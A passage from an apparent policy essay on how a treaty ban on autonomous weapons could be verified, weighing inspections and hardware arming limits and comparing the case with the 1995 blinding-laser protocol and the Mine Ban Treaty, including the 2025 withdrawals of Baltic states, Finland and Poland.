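| Inspection of software | A version or target list that differs from the declared one | Load the forbidden version after the inspection |
| Examination of wreckage | The software actually used, if the chip is readable | Encrypt the chip |

Random inspection is good at finding forbidden software that is already installed. If 1 per cent of an army's drones carry it, inspectors who examine 300 drones chosen at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. But they cannot detect software that soldiers load after the inspection. Small Wars Journal makes a similar point about armies' own rules, which assume that a weapon's abilities don't change after the army buys it.

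Physical limits are easier to check than limits in software. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must detect and engage a single target object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself. An inspector can count the submunitions. A treaty on autonomous weapons could similarly require that the warhead arm only after it receives a signal from an operator, through a circuit that software cannot bypass. Removing this limit would require altering the hardware, not just the software. But a drone could then not attack if the operator's signal was jammed, so states would probably accept such a rule only for some types of weapon.

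The difficulty of verifying a ban also depends on what the treaty prohibits. To verify a ban on targeting people, inspectors could look for "person" in a weapon's target list, although a label such as "warm moving object" would hide the purpose. To verify a ban on unpredictable weapons, they would need access not just to the weapon but to its test results and a description of its training data, which Türkiye has already said no state should have to share.

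Verification would therefore be poor at catching a few secret drones. It would be better at detecting routine use, because an army that relies on autonomous selection has to write manuals, train crews and issue orders, so thousands of people will know. Some of them will talk, and some drones will come down intact. Whether that is enough depends on how much an army could gain before discovery and whether other states would then respond.

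### Lasers and landmines

Small Wars Journal's article advises Washington to support international standards on testing and accountability instead of a total ban, which adversaries might ignore. Earlier bans give that worry some support, but the two most-cited cases turned out differently.

In 1995 the CCW parties prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company had recently put one on sale, and the United States had been developing another, but no army had used them widely. The protocol has held well even though it provides for no inspections. The ICRC attributes such successes to timing, because every army can comply with a ban on a weapon that none has yet fielded.

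Timing is probably only part of the explanation. Armies also gave up little, since they had other ways to disable a soldier, and the protocol still allows range-finding and targeting lasers even if they blind someone by accident. The case shows that states can renounce a weapon early without inspections, but not that they would renounce one they badly wanted.

States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, after the weapons had killed and maimed people for decades. Restrictions adopted under the CCW in 1980 and tightened in 1996 had not satisfied most governments. More than 160 states eventually joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The ICRC says military powers are reluctant to give up mines before potential adversaries do. Even so, the treaty's members destroyed tens of millions of mines, and recorded casualties worldwide fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about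 nine a day in 2013, before new wars pushed them up again.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland followed in July and Poland in August, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. Their governments argued that Russia, which never joined the treaty, threatened them and that they needed every means of defending their borders. Ukraine announced in mid-2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not let a state at war end its obligations by withdrawing.

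Only five of the treaty's more than 160 members left, and they did so openly, with the six months' notice that the treaty requires. But they were among the members most exposed to an attack by a state that had kept its mines. They left when mines became valuable to them again, which is the situation that matters most for any ban on a useful weapon.

Learned autonomous weapons are much more like mines than blinding lasers. They are cheap, defenders want them, and armies have begun to use them. According to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, Beskrestnov said in October 2026 that Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of autonomous Molniyas a day around Zaporizhzhia, though he did not say how many picked their own targets. Lee expects Russia to put AI into its Geran drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban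 AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the CCW parties are working towards an accord only by 2028 and have not settled its legal force. A mine is also easier to recognise than a setting in a drone's software, so cheating on a ban would be harder to prove than cheating on the mine treaty.

The parallel with mines is imperfect because many governments had their own reason to give mines up. Mines stay in the ground for decades and injure the children of the people who laid them. One-way drones leave no such danger behind unless they fail to explode.

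Autonomous weapons that target people are closer to the blinding lasers banned in 1995, because reports of their use remain few and unconfirmed. An early ban is still possible, but it would have less time to become established than the laser ban had. An army that already has drones for finding trucks may need only new training images and a new target list to use them against soldiers, whereas a software update can't turn a laser range-finder into a weapon designed to blind people. If states agree on a ban, the record of the mine treaty suggests that most members would comply, that Russia might never join, and that the countries on Russia's border would be the first to reconsider their membership.
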